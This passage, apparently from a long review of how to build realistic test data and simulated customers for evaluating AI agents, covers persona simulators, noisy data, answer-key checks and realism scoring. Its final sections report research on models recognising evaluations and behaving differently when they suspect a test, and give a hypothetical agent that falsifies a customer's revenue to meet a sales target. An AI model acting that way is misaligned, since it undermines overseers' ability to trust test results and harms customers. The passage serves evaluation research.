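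A demanding tone made little difference, raising the novice's score by 0.039, or by about 0.02 with the unanswered runs included. Removing names and addresses from the naive-unsure tickets lowered the score by 0.141, and all three agents did worse. Tseng and colleagues conclude that the agents depend on how much of a ticket they can check, not on how confident it sounds.

The naive and naive-unsure tickets complicate this conclusion, because the score fell by 0.182 between them although the number of checkable details stayed the same. Tseng and colleagues explain that a definite claim gives the agent something to disprove. The agent can check "the router port is failing" but not "something is wrong". This is plausible, but most of the fall comes from Claude Code, which dropped from 0.911 to 0.486, while SADE lost 0.075 and ReAct 0.119. The rewrite also removed the user's demand for a particular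 repair, so it changed more than the user's certainty.

The agents usually disproved the complaint but kept searching until they found a harmless oddity in the network, which they reported as the cause. On the standard tickets, SADE made this mistake most often, in 24% of its answered runs, perhaps because its playbooks gave it more places to look. It was still the best of the three on the tickets without detail, though a company that tested agents only on well-written tickets would rank it last. With unanswered runs counted as zero, SADE's score falls from about 0.72 on the standard tickets to 0.55 on those without detail, ReAct's from 0.82 to 0.47, and Claude Code's from 0.80 to 0.14.

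Part of this damage comes from the design of the test. A real technician who received the ticket without detail would ask which site it came from, but the agents in FaulT-Bench have nobody to ask, so they have to search the whole network within 20 turns. An agent that could ask the user one question might do much better. Each ticket is also a single message, so the test can't measure how a user's personality affects a longer conversation.

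A more serious limit is that all the rewritten tickets concern networks with no fault. Tseng and colleagues also wrote misleading tickets for broken networks, 24 that blamed the wrong device and 24 that gave the wrong cause. The agents scored 0.957 and 0.911 on these, close to the 0.932 they scored on accurate tickets, because a stopped service or a missing route shows up in the agent's checks whatever the user believes. But those tickets were wrong in specific ways, so they don't test how agents handle vague descriptions of a fault. Vagueness might matter less when there is a fault to find, or it might matter more because the agent doesn't know where to start.

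The results therefore can't be applied to an ordinary help desk, where most tickets presumably describe real problems. If one ticket in ten were a false alarm and vagueness had no effect on the others, removing the details from every ticket would lower the average score by only about 0.04. The researchers wrote the tickets themselves because real ones are hard to obtain, so they can't say how common false alarms or vague tickets are. They could test how vagueness affects scores on real faults by writing vague versions of their 80 accurate tickets.

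## Letting personality shape phrasing and behaviour

Personality affects what customers write and how they react to questions, delays and mistakes. FaulT-Bench tested only the wording, and found that a demanding tone mattered much less than missing detail. To put personality into a test, builders give a language model a persona, which is a description of a person's traits, knowledge and manner. The model can then rewrite a finished message as that person would, or play the person through a whole conversation.

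An impatient rewrite of Dana's clean message might read, "Need liability cover for my roofing firm today. 14 people, $2.4 million last year, shingle roofs, no open flame. How long is this going to take?" The rewrite keeps every fact, so the answer key stays the same, and every agent receives the same words. This tests whether the agent can cope with a different style, but not what happens when it asks for something Dana has already said.

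A simulated Dana can reply, "I told you that already," give shorter answers after the third question and threaten to go to another insurer. This tests whether the agent still finds out about the open flame or skips the question to placate her. The drawback is that the noise depends on how the agent behaves. A slow agent provokes more anger than a quick one, as it would with real customers, so two agents no longer face the same amount of noise. The log therefore has to record what set off each outburst.

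### Rewriting test questions in 1,200 voices

In *Persona-Augmented Benchmarking*, Truong, Fogliato and colleagues (2025) rewrote the questions of three existing tests. They first chose 100 short descriptions of people, mostly about jobs and interests, that differed as much as possible in wording. They then made twelve versions of each by adding one attribute: a native language (Chinese, English or Spanish), a gender or sexual identity (male, female or LGBTQ+), a level of education (three levels) or an age group (teenager, adult or elderly).

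A language model rewrote each question as each of the 1,200 personas would. Its instructions were to keep all the information, add nothing, and refuse if it wasn't confident it could do this. They also required correct grammar and common words, so typos are unlikely to explain the results. A model then checked whether the correct answer still followed from each rewritten text, and the researchers dropped those that failed. They chose a checker that seldom passed a damaged text, although it also rejected some good ones.

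This filter preserves the correct answer, but other content in the message can still change. Suppose the model rewrites "Our revenue last year was $2.4 million" as "I guess we made something like 2.4 million". The correct answer is still "eligible", so the filter would probably keep the text, but a careful underwriter might now ask for the exact figure. Hedging like this was more common in the personas with the lowest scores, so some of the measured loss may come from changed content.

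The researchers tested ten models and compared the results with those for the same questions rewritten in standard American English. This comparison separates the effect of the persona from the effect of rewriting.

| Test | Spread between personas for one model | Average gap between best and worst personas | Example: Qwen3 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about a passage | 27–55% | 20 | From 0.14 to 0.12 |
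| Common-sense questions | 9–46% | 11 | From 0.78 to 0.73 |
| Data-science programming | 43–80% | 28 | From 0.18 to 0.12 |

Truong and colleagues describe the average gaps as percentage points, but Qwen's scores fell by only 2, 5 and 6 points. The gaps are probably relative changes, which look large when the original score is low. The tests also consist of single questions, so they don't show how much an agent's score would fall if it could ask the customer to explain.

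Fourteen personas ranked in the bottom quarter on all three tests for at least six of the ten models. Nine of them had less than a high school education and four were elderly. The rewriting model supplied its own idea of how such people write, which may be a stereotype, so these rankings don't show that the tested models serve real people like them badly. Truong and colleagues make the same point and describe the texts instead. The worst-scoring texts had simpler sentences, a middle-school reading level and more expressions of uncertainty.

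The insurer's builder can avoid the problem by describing the writing style rather than the person. With an instruction like "short sentences, two hedges per message", the builder can count those features in real inquiries and check for them in the generated ones, which isn't possible with "elderly". Truong and colleagues deliberately avoided style instructions because they wanted more varied texts, but that variety matters less in a test that uses known doses of noise.

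### Customers who lose patience

*Non-Collaborative User Simulators for Tool Agents* (Shim, Song and colleagues) adds four kinds of difficult behaviour to a cooperative simulated user. The user may ask for a service the agent can't provide, make small talk and complain if the agent ignores it, lose patience, or send short, unfinished messages.

An impatient user may lose their temper when the agent reports that it has failed, or when it delays after the user has supplied everything the task requires. The chance of an outburst is 50% at the first trigger and rises by ten percentage points with each later one, so after three reported failures there is about a 94% chance that the user has lost their temper. The outburst may be abuse, a threat or a demand to hurry, and the user remains cynical for the rest of the conversation.

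Real customers sometimes calm down after an apology, but this user never does, so the test can't reward an agent for calming the user down. The user is still more realistic than one who is rude from the first word, because something in the conversation triggers the anger.

The simulator also keeps the tasks solvable. It divides the user's goal into facts, tracks which ones the user has mentioned and makes sure the rest come up before the conversation ends. A second check stops the user from leaving while the agent is still waiting for a confirmation. An angry Dana would therefore still state her revenue, but the test can't measure how many customers an agent drives away.

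### Finding a direction for impatience

Most simulated users get their personality from written instructions, and the effect tends to fade as the conversation goes on. *Impatient Users Confuse AI Agents* (He, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) presents a method, TraitBasis, that instead changes the activations of the model playing the user. Activations are the lists of numbers a language model computes at each layer as it processes text.

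The builder first writes pairs of replies to the same message, one with the trait and one without. If the agent asks about open flame, the impatient reply might be, "Shingles only, I said that. Can we get on with it?" and the neutral one, "No, we only do shingle roofs." The model processes both conversations, and the method averages the activations over all the words at a given layer. Subtracting the neutral average from the impatient one removes much of what the two have in common, such as the subject of roofing. The average difference over n pairs is the direction for that trait:

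v = (1/n) × Σ (aᵢ with the trait − aᵢ without it)

Here aᵢ is the average activation for one version of pair i. While the model writes the user's next message, the program adds a multiple of this direction to the current activations h:

h ← h + αv

A larger α gives a more impatient user, and an α of zero leaves the model unchanged. To make Dana both impatient and sceptical, the program adds the two directions, each with its own α. He et al. find a separate direction at every layer, generate a ten-turn conversation with each, and have five people pick the conversation in which the trait is clearest.

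The method needs only about four pairs per trait and no retraining. But the builder must be able to read and change the model's activations, which rules out models available only through a company's online service.

### Do the traits last?

He and colleagues compared TraitBasis with three other methods: prompting GPT-4.1 with written instructions, fine-tuning a model on about 13,000 examples, and LoRA, which trains a small add-on for each trait. Each method produced 240 conversations covering four traits at three intensities. The table shows how people judged them.

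| Method | Realism rating | Stronger version recognised (%) | Trait faded (%) | Trait grew (%) | Trait stayed constant (%) | Both of two traits identified (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 1,530 | 75.0 | 94.3 | 4.4 | 1.3 | 37.9 |
| Fine-tuning | 1,561 | 95.0 | 65.7 | 29.4 | 5.0 | 51.9 |
| LoRA | 1,285 | 68.8 | 86.0 | 9.6 | 4.5 | Not tested |
| TraitBasis | 1,624 | 97.5 | 22.9 | 52.4 | 24.8 | 62.5 |

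The realism rating works like a chess rating, so a 63-point lead means people would prefer TraitBasis to fine-tuning about 59% of the time. This lead is uncertain because the ratings have margins of error of more than 40 points. The difference in stability is much larger. Annotators compared the first and last four user messages and found that the trait had faded in nearly all the prompted conversations.

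TraitBasis kept the trait constant in only a quarter of conversations, though, and strengthened it in half. He and colleagues regard this as realistic escalation, which may be right for a customer who is making no progress, but it is a disadvantage for controlled noise. A builder who sets Dana's impatience to medium may have a furious Dana by the tenth message, while the logged setting is still "medium". The builder therefore has to measure the dose from the finished conversation, for example by rating each message.

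Mixing traits also has limits. When the researchers prompted for impatience and incoherence together, annotators noticed the impatience every time but the incoherence in only 2.5% of cases. With TraitBasis, they noticed impatience in 95% of cases and incoherence in 42.5%. A language model was a poor substitute for these annotators. It identified both traits most often in the prompted conversations, apparently because it relied on phrases such as "I'm confused", although real people can show confusion without saying so.

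Newer models probably hold a persona better than GPT-4.1 did. *AgentPersonaBench* (2026) gives models a full profile and tests whether one unnamed trait in it affects what they do. The best model acted on the trait in up to 84.7% of cases, but only 37.9–64.3% of cases passed in all four kinds of interaction. A builder should therefore check that an impatient Dana both sounds and acts impatient.

### What difficult customers cost an agent

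He and colleagues used TraitBasis to build τ-Trait, a version of the customer-service test τ-bench in which the simulated users are difficult. They kept its airline and shop tasks and wrote 35 new ones for a telephone company and an online medical service. The table shows the change in success compared with the ordinary simulated user, averaged over three runs.

| Setting | User's trait | GLM-4.5 (%) | GPT-4o (%) | Kimi K2 (%) |
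|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | Confusion | −16.9 | −5.0 | −9.5 |
| Airline | Impatience | −12.8 | −4.4 | −6.2 |
| Airline | Incoherence | −12.2 | −6.7 | −7.1 |
| Airline | Scepticism | −11.0 | −6.7 | −11.8 |
| Airline | Average of the four | −13.2 | −5.7 | −8.7 |
| Shop | Confusion | −5.4 | −34.2 | −45.7 |
| Shop | Impatience | −2.6 | −25.9 | −31.2 |
| Shop | Incoherence | −0.5 | −22.9 | −21.4 |
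| Shop | Scepticism | +0.2 | −29.2 | −21.9 |
| Shop | Average of the four | −2.1 | −28.1 | −30.0 |
| Telephone and medical | Confusion | −16.8 | −14.0 | −18.1 |
| Telephone and medical | Impatience | −3.9 | −16.9 | −14.7 |
| Telephone and medical | Incoherence | −2.3 | −8.7 | −4.5 |
| Telephone and medical | Scepticism | +0.8 | −11.5 | −11.4 |
| Telephone and medical | Average of the four | −5.5 | −12.8 | −12.2 |

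People quote the maximum loss as both 30% and 46%. The table shows that 46% is Kimi K2's loss with confused shop customers, and 30% is the same model's average over all four traits in the shop. The range of average losses also depends on the version. It is 2% to 30% here, but 4% to 20% in the abstract that He and colleagues published in July 2026. Anyone who cites the test should give the version and say whether a figure is an average or a maximum.

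Confusion did the most damage in six of the nine combinations of model and setting, but some of the "confusion" in this test may be anger or suspicion. In one of the four published pairs for that trait, a customer calls a refund delay ridiculous, and in another, the customer dismisses a link as a scam. Annotators recognised confusion in at least 82.5% of the mixed conversations that included it, but anger wasn't one of the options they could choose.

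The models' ranking also changes between settings. GLM-4.5 lost the most with airline passengers and almost nothing with shop customers, where the other two lost more than a quarter. The insurer couldn't use these results to predict which trait would cause problems for its own agent.

The simulated user may cause some failures. In one published conversation, a simulated patient wants a follow-up appointment. The agent offers four appointment times and asks the patient to choose, but the patient asks for a more detailed explanation and then ends the conversation without choosing. The agent couldn't have booked the appointment because its rules require confirmation first. The checks that Shim and colleagues built would have kept this patient in the conversation.

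The simulated customer's satisfaction is a poor measure of the agent's success. *GAUGE* (2026) tests agents with six groups of personas that differ in patience, cooperativeness and assertiveness. Agents did equally well with anxious and sceptical customers, but the two groups' satisfaction differed by 1.2 points on a seven-point scale. If the insurer graded its agent on how pleased Dana seemed, the score would depend heavily on the personality the builder had chosen for Dana.

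### Evolving personas from real conversations

He and colleagues chose their four traits themselves. *Beyond Cooperative Simulators* (2026) instead describes Persona Policies, a system that searches for traits by comparing simulated users with real ones. It starts with a short program that lists behaviours, called axes, which are on or off for each persona. One prompt in the program makes a language model invent a varied group of personas, and another turns each persona into detailed instructions for the simulated user.

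The system has these users talk to an agent and reduces each conversation to 19 numbers, such as words per message, the rate of polite phrases and the share of identifying details in the first message. It then scores the program on how likely a classifier trained on real and simulated users is to label its users as real, and on how well the group covers the range of real behaviour. A language model reads the scores and excerpts from the best and worst conversations, then edits the program. The cycle repeats up to 70 times.

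The original axes were terse, sceptical, frustrated and ambiguous. In one of the evolved programs, the axes describe actions more than moods:

| Axis | What the user does when it is on |
|---|---|
| Bursty | Splits a thought into three or more short messages |
| Information gating | Gives at most one fact per message |
| Digital dialect | Types in lower case with typos and abbreviations |
| Selective attention | Answers only the last thing the agent mentioned |
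| Emotional leakage | Becomes abrupt or passive-aggressive when the agent is slow |

These axes are useful to a test builder because most are countable in a log. The evolved users resembled real people about as well when the researchers started the search with polite, forthcoming, trusting and patient users instead of difficult ones.

The next table compares the average user in an online shop test.

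| Measure | Real people | Evolved personas | Default simulated user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words per message | 9.2 | 11.4 | 54.6 |
| Words in the first message | 20 | 13 | 72 |
| Rate of polite phrases | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.50 |
| Rate of formal phrases | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.75 |
| Rate of emotional phrases | 0.008 | 0.012 | 0.100 |

On average across all 19 measures, the evolved personas overlapped with 79% of the distribution for real people, compared with 56% for the default user. Sixteen annotators judged the evolved users to be human 80.4% of the time, compared with 80.0% for real people and 46.5% for the default user.

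These scores depend more on how users type than on which facts they give. The rate of very short messages, the number of words per message and the variation in length account for about two thirds of the classifier's decisions in the shop test. A program can therefore score well by writing short, uneven messages, even if its simulated users withhold the revenue figure far more often than real customers do. A builder would also need to weight the personas by how often they appear in a log.

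The search also produced some caricatures. The evolved program instructs the model to use extreme contrasts and avoid average users. Users with information gating must withhold at least half of what the agent asks for. In one task, a customer named Yusuf wants to exchange a jacket for a red half-zip one and to change his default address. The table shows four of the personas the generator created for him.

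| Yusuf's persona | Information gating | Part of the instructions | Classifier's probability of human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anxious commuter | On | Mention only the colour red at first | 0.84 |
| Legal clerk | Off | Withhold the email address | 0.25 |
| Retired teacher | On | "Forget" the half zip and misspell the email address | 0.98 |
| Software engineer | Off | Ignore the request for an email address and "forget" the address change | 0.71 |

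With gating off, a user is supposed to give every identifying detail in the first message, but the clerk and the engineer both withhold the email address. A builder who grouped results by axis would count both as cooperative. The log should therefore record what the user did in the conversation as well as the settings.

The instructions are also supposed to change only how Yusuf communicates, not what he wants. But an agent that searches for the teacher's misspelled address won't find his account, and the engineer may never mention that he wants to change his address. If the answer key still requires that change, the agent can fail for not making a change nobody requested. The teacher, who squints at his tablet and blames technology, is also an age stereotype, and the classifier gave him the highest score of the four.

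The system may be more useful for training agents, where a few faulty tasks do less harm. The researchers trained one copy of Gemma 4 31B on conversations with the default user and another on a mixture that included the evolved personas. They tested both on shop tasks, using written instructions to give users He and colleagues' four difficult traits. The untrained model solved 65% of the 40 tasks with the default user but only 18% with difficult users. Training on default users raised success with difficult users to 21%, and training on the mixture raised it to 25%. Most of the difference between the two trained copies came from confused users.

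In live chats with 36 participants, the copy trained on the mixture completed 36.4% of tasks and the other copy 29.5%. The 23% improvement reported in the paper is relative. The absolute difference is seven points, which could easily be chance, since each copy took part in only about 120 chats. Unwanted actions also fell, from 18.6% to 10.2%.

### Personas from business records

A company with a new agent may have no real conversations to learn from, but it usually has records about its customers. In *From Business Metrics to Behavioral Personas*, Zhang, Ling and colleagues build personas for an agent that deals with sellers. They turn figures about each seller's business into a persona with seven adjustable personality dimensions. To protect the sellers' privacy, they use synthetic figures with the same statistical properties as real ones.

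The insurer's records might show that Dana has contacted it four times about the same unanswered inquiry. That gives her a reason to be impatient, which a persona such as "bad-tempered roofer" lacks. But such records contain little about how she types. The evolved personas match real typing but have invented lives. An insurer with both kinds of data could take the situation from its records and the phrasing from its logs.

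The personality settings are hard to calibrate. Zhang and colleagues found that changing a setting had a large effect in 41% of the combinations of a personality dimension and a measured behaviour, but the relationship was strongly linear in only 19%. Doubling Dana's impatience might do nothing, or might turn her from polite to abusive. The builder should run a few conversations at each setting and measure the behaviour, such as the share of questions Dana leaves unanswered.

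Zhang and colleagues also wrote ten difficult personas to provoke five kinds of failure. A basic agent failed in 61% of cases, and an agent that reasoned step by step failed in 50%. Agents that kept a running record of what they believed about the conversation failed in 23–25%, about 37 percentage points less than the basic agent. The advantage was the same for stronger and weaker models. Because these personas are worst-case noise, the failure rates don't apply to ordinary sellers.

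A company may not need its own records to build personas if it can find data on similar customers. *Data-Driven Persona-Conditioned Agents for A/B Test Simulation* (2026) uses simulated users to predict which of two designs real users will prefer. Personas from public data did about as well as those from the platform's own data, and the most important factor was that the data came from the same field. Predicting a preference is much simpler than holding a conversation, so this result may not apply to customer service.

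Whatever the source, it helps to keep a customer's identity separate from their behaviour. *A Three-Tier Persona Vector for Controllable User Simulation in Agentic Evaluation* (2026) gives simulated users separate settings for demographics, lasting traits and emotional reactions to the situation. Across 64,698 conversations, the share of goals achieved varied by 15.8 percentage points between personas. With separate settings, the insurer's builder can make Dana impatient because a client needs proof of cover by noon, without changing her age or education. If the agent then does worse, the builder can be more confident that her impatience is the cause, and not the way a model writes when playing a 60-year-old roofer.

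## Checking that answers stay correct and the data looks real

A change that looks harmless in one record can make a stored answer wrong, because many questions depend on several records. The table shows four examples from the insurer's database of applications.

| Noise | Question | Clean answer | Possible answers after the noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| "14 March" and "9 March" both become "March" | Which roofing firm applied last? | Calder | Calder or the other firm |
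| Calder gets a duplicate record | How many roofing firms have applied? | 41 | 41 firms, but 42 records |
| 999999 replaces the third of four revenues ($1.2, $1.8, $2.4 and $3.0 million) | What is the average revenue? | $2.1 million | $2.0 million without the missing figure, $1.75 million with 999999 included |
| Three of 30 "declined" entries become "DECLINED" | How many applications did the insurer decline? | 30 | 30, or 27 if the search is case-sensitive |

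Blurring the date destroyed information, so the builder must either change the key to accept a report of the tie or drop the question. The duplicate and the placeholder need a clearer question, such as "Count each firm once" or "Leave out firms with no revenue figure". The capital letters require no change, because a careful clerk would read both spellings the same way, and a stored answer of 27 would be wrong.

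### How Era by Eon builds a company and its answers

Gruenbaum and colleagues' Era by Eon generator avoids most of these problems by generating data in a fixed order. A program first creates the facts that the whole company shares, starting with employees, then customers, then deals, support tickets, calls and messages. This way, a ticket always comes from a contact at an existing customer. Simulators of 66 business products, including Salesforce and Slack, then each hold the part of these facts that the real product would hold. At the insurer, Calder would have one customer number and one revenue figure, which would be copied to every system that needed them.

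The company also has internal databases, which a language model designs from a list of business questions. The model chooses the tables and columns and specifies how to fill each column and what rows each question needs. A program, rather than the model, then writes the rows and the answers, copying the shared facts and inventing only the details specific to the database.

The program then plants rows for each question, including near misses, which meet every condition but one. Suppose the question is "How many roofing contractors have revenue below $3 million and use no open flame?" The program might plant these four firms:

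| Firm | Trade | Revenue | Open flame | Does it count? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calder Roofing | Roofing | $2.4 million | No | Yes |
| Hale Roofing | Roofing | $3.4 million | No | No |
| Dunmore Roofing | Roofing | $1.9 million | Yes | No |
| Pike Gutters | Gutter cleaning | $2.2 million | No | No |

The correct answer is 1. An agent that ignores any one of the three conditions counts an extra firm and answers 2. It could still get the right number by luck if it wrongly left out Calder and included Hale, so asking for the firms' names as well is safer.

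The program adds dirty values, such as inconsistent capitals and placeholder text, only after planting these rows. It must not change identifiers or any value copied from the shared facts. If a typo changed Calder's customer number in one table, no agent could reliably connect Calder's application to its revenue. A final check compares each copied value with its source and rejects the whole database if any differ.

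Finally, the program runs every question against the finished tables and stores the result. This catches rows that meet the conditions by coincidence, which an answer key based only on the planted rows would miss. A new seed produces new values, and the program recomputes the answers from them.

Protecting shared values makes the data tidier than a real company's. Gruenbaum and colleagues plant duplicate customers in the simulated sales system, but a customer's name and revenue always match between that system and an internal database. An agent therefore gets little practice at deciding whether "Calder Roofing" and "Calder Rfg Inc" are the same firm. To test this, a builder can damage the name and leave another link, such as an email address, intact.

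Computing answers from the finished data can also produce errors, as the "DECLINED" example shows. A literal search of the noisy table finds 27 applications, so the program would store the wrong answer. Ma and colleagues avoid this by deriving their answers from clean data, but that method fails for the blurred date because it stores "Calder", which no agent can work out any more. A careful builder would compute every answer both ways and inspect the questions where the results differ.

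### Reachable answers and lazy solvers

An agent must be able to reach the correct answer with its tools, so Gruenbaum and colleagues run an audit that reads facts back through those tools and compares them with the stored answers. The audit found a question that required matching recorded calls to customer contacts. The answer key matched them by an internal identifier that the call system doesn't show to its users, so an agent can match them only by email address.

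Noise can break the same link. If the builder misspells Dana's email address in the call system, the agent may be unable to find her call, even though the fact it needs is still there. The audit therefore has to run on the noisy version too. Any question that every agent gets wrong, as happened with one of Era's 33 test questions, is also worth checking because the data or the answer key may be wrong.

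The opposite problem is a question that is easier than it looks. If almost no roofing firm in the database used open flame, an agent that never checked for it would usually still count correctly. Gruenbaum and colleagues look for such questions with "lazy solvers", programs written to skip part of the work. One drops a condition, another reads a single table when the question needs two, and a third totals all the rows without filtering. If a lazy solver gets exactly the right answer, the builder has to add better near misses or replace the question.

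The lazy solvers run on the finished database because noise can make a near miss ineffective. For example, if the noise blanks out Dunmore's trade, an agent that doesn't check for open flame can't see that Dunmore does roofing, so it leaves the firm out of its count and still gets the right answer of 1.

Other programs check the answer key for three faults: ties, questions whose wording contains the answer, and fractional answers that allow no margin for rounding. A question about the three customers with the most tickets is unfair if two customers tie for third place. In the simulated products, Gruenbaum and colleagues drop such a question for the company where the tie occurs but keep it for the others.

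Builders also check that the rows match the design, including the amount of noise. If the plan leaves 5% of a column empty but the finished column is 30% empty, the program has a bug, and questions that depend on the column may no longer make sense.

Some faults don't show up in any single column. If a program shuffled the revenue column, Calder might get the revenue of a hotel chain, even though the column would still contain the same values. To detect this, the researchers train a classifier to tell the generated rows from a shuffled copy. If it can't, the columns are unrelated, and the answer to a question such as "Do larger firms make more claims?" is random.

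### A score for realism

A company can pass all these checks and still look artificial. Gruenbaum and colleagues score the shared company facts from 0 to 100 on five axes, using reference statistics for real businesses.

| Axis | What it measures | What would lower the insurer's score |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal | The distribution of each field | Urgent tickets are as common as routine ones |
| Joint | Relationships between fields | Revenue has no connection with the number of employees |
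| Temporal | Working hours, seasons and the order of events | The insurer decides on an application before it arrives |
| Structural | The number of related records | Every customer has exactly four messages |
| Content | Variety and consistency of the text | The subject line is about a claim and the message is about a password |

The scorecard skips checks that the company is too small for, since an insurer with three tickets might otherwise score badly for a narrow vocabulary. It also reports the share of checks it ran, since such a company might score well only because almost no checks applied to it.

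A separate program, the detector, checks for signs that the data was generated, such as customers named Dunn, Dunn2 and Dunn3, timestamps that advance in equal steps, and a filler sentence that appears in hundreds of records. It reports the share of records with at least one such sign.

The first version of the generator averaged 61.8 across 23 companies, and the detector flagged 55.2% of records. The researchers then repeatedly fixed the worst problem the two programs reported. After five rounds, the average score was 97.0, the worst company's score had risen from 48.6 to 92.8, and the detector flagged no records. The researchers also corrected some faulty checks but recalculated the original scores with the final scorecard, so the comparison is fair in that respect.

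The improvement is less convincing as evidence of realism because the researchers tuned the generator to the same two programs that measured it. Replacing the numbered names is certain to improve the result from a detector that searches for them, but it doesn't show that the new data is free of artificial patterns nobody thought to search for. The researchers also score every change on a seed they never used during development. This guards against improvements that work only for particular companies, but they score the new seed with the same checks.

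The reference statistics are also uncertain. Most come from published sources or the operational data of Eon, the company behind the benchmark, but some are estimates. The researchers mark the estimates and acknowledge that a wrong target would pull the generator towards a wrong distribution. The generated data could then score highly by matching an incorrect estimate.

Gruenbaum and colleagues report no scorecard or detector result for a real company, which makes both numbers harder to interpret. Real archives contain automatic replies that repeat the same sentence hundreds of times and jobs that run at exact intervals, so a real company might well have more than zero flagged records. In that case, the generated records are again too clean. The five axes also don't count errors such as misspellings and duplicates, so a score of 97 is not evidence that the amount of noise is right.

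### What people think looks real

Human judges can notice problems that no program searches for. In *Using Large Language Models to Generate Authentic Multi-agent Knowledge Work Datasets*, Heim, Jilek and colleagues (2024) asked 29 people to rate the realism of 25 emails and meeting minutes on a scale from 1 to 7. Each of the five categories, such as meeting invitations, had one real document and four generated ones. The real emails came from the public archive of Enron, a bankrupt energy company, and the real minutes came from a research collection. A small Llama chat model wrote the rest. The raters didn't know how many documents were real.

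Real documents received a rating of 5 or more in 74% of cases, and generated ones in 53%. Generated documents received a 3 or less in 38% of cases, compared with 15% for real ones. Builders should compare their data with a figure like 74% rather than 100%, since people doubt even real documents about a quarter of the time.

Many raters also explained their ratings. Of the comments on low-rated generated documents, 32% criticised generic content or a lack of detail, 17% unconvincing names, addresses or phone numbers, and 16% repetitive wording. Others objected to odd greetings, excessive enthusiasm, or authors who referred to themselves in the third person. Giving the model two real documents as examples made no noticeable difference to the ratings.

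Mistakes sometimes made a document more convincing. In 16% of the comments on highly rated real documents, raters cited spelling or grammar mistakes as a sign of authenticity, and in 12% they cited formatting mistakes. But in about half of the comments on real documents with low ratings, they complained of poor writing or structure. Heim and colleagues suggest adding surface noise to generated text in the form of a few errors. This would not fix the most common complaint, that the text is generic. "We discused the projcet and agreed next steps" is still generic despite its misspellings. A specific sentence such as "Dana wants the certificate before the Thursday job on Elm Street" would be convincing even with perfect spelling.

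The study's most important result, the one for real documents, depends on only five of them. Most raters had a background in computer science, and an underwriter would probably notice different flaws in an insurance file. The language model is also several generations old, and current models write in more detail, so the gap might be smaller today. The raters judged documents one at a time, so they could not have noticed if 500 emails in a corpus all opened with the same sentence, a kind of problem the detector finds easily.

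Realism ratings for synthetic data are hard to interpret unless the same experts also rate real data. Salesforce's *Introducing eVerse* reports that 90% of domain experts rated its synthetic data as realistic or very realistic, but it doesn't give the number of experts or any ratings of real data.

### Models can recognise a test

Realistic data also matters when testing whether an agent behaves properly when it has an opportunity not to. The insurer might give its agent a sales target and permission to edit the customer database, then see whether it lowers a roofing firm's revenue from $3.4 million to $2.4 million to make the firm eligible. If the agent can tell that the firm is invented, it may follow the rules only because it expects somebody to check, or break them because it believes that nothing in a simulation matters.

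In 2025, Needham and colleagues made the first systematic measurement of how well models can tell tests from real use. They had models judge 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources. The standard score for such judgements, AUROC, is the probability that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best scores in the 2025 study were 0.83 overall and 0.95 for agent transcripts.

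Li and colleagues repeated the exercise with newer tests and 12 models. Scores ranged from 0.76 (Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) to 0.89 (Claude Opus 4.6). Within each company's family, the newest model scored highest, so models released since then are probably better still. The researchers also found that the result depends on details of the method, such as which agent is in the conversations. Every model rated conversations with Claude Opus 4.5 the most like real use. An insurer that compares its tests with real conversations should therefore use the same agent in both, or it may measure the difference between two models' styles.

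Williams, Sheahan and colleagues found a much starker contrast in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. When asked directly, GPT-5.2 classified 98.9–100% of the transcripts from six groups of conventional tests as tests, but only 5.38% of real ChatGPT conversations. Obvious features of the format, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called "solution.py", largely explained its judgements. The researchers then took real conversations, removed everything after a user's message and had the model write a new reply. GPT-5.2 classified only 5.12% of these as tests, about the same as for the real conversations. This is strong evidence that tests built from real user messages are hard for a model to recognise, but outside test builders rarely have such messages.

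These experiments ask the model whether it is looking at a test, and the question may make it suspect one. Researchers can also check whether a model mentions being tested in its reasoning without being asked. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models would sabotage safety research. Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned the possibility of a test in 36.3% of cases with its reasoning switched on, and a preview version of Claude Opus 4.5 did so in 17.1%. Such counts are probably too low, because a model can suspect a test without mentioning it.

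A model's internal activations could in principle show whether it represents a prompt as a test. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) found that a simple classifier could use these activations to tell test prompts from real ones, and *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found the same in six open models, with AUROC above 0.7. But *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) shows that the wording and layout of the prompts largely predict which group they belong to. The classifiers may therefore be partly detecting exam-like wording and layout rather than whether the model represents the prompt as a test.

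It is less clear how much recognition changes behaviour. OpenAI states that models' awareness of being tested has already influenced some alignment test results. In 2025, Abdelnabi and Salem changed models' activations to make the models more or less aware of being tested. According to *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), this shifted safety-related behaviour, but the size and even the direction of the shift differed between models. A builder therefore can't assume that a recognisable test always makes an agent look better than it is.

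### Does more realism hide the test?

Several teams have tried to make tests harder for models to recognise, mostly with Petri, an open-source program in which one language model plays the user and the tools to test another. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added more detailed, less contrived scenarios and a classifier that sends implausible messages back for rewriting. Together, these changes reduced signs of test awareness in Claude models by a median of 47.3%. The classifier alone reduced them by 37.2%, and the new scenarios alone by 21.7%.

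The developers made the opportunities for misconduct less obvious by moving them later in the conversation and surrounding them with mundane content. Several models then took fewer drastic steps on their own initiative, apparently because some of them missed the opportunity. If the insurer hides the editable revenue field among 40 other fields, an agent may pass the conduct test simply because it missed the field. The log should therefore record whether the agent ever read it.

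Later work uses a stricter measure, the realism win rate. A model sees one test transcript and one real transcript and picks the one that looks more real. If it can't tell them apart, it picks the test about half the time. In *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) gave Petri real instructions, tool descriptions and code in place of invented ones. The judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, was then much less likely to cite "too clean" as its reason for spotting the test, which is the most direct sign that tidiness makes tests recognizable.

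*Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that uses more computation for every simulated message and tool result. It writes four versions of each and revises them twice using criticism from a copy of the tested model. The copy then chooses the version that looks most like real use.

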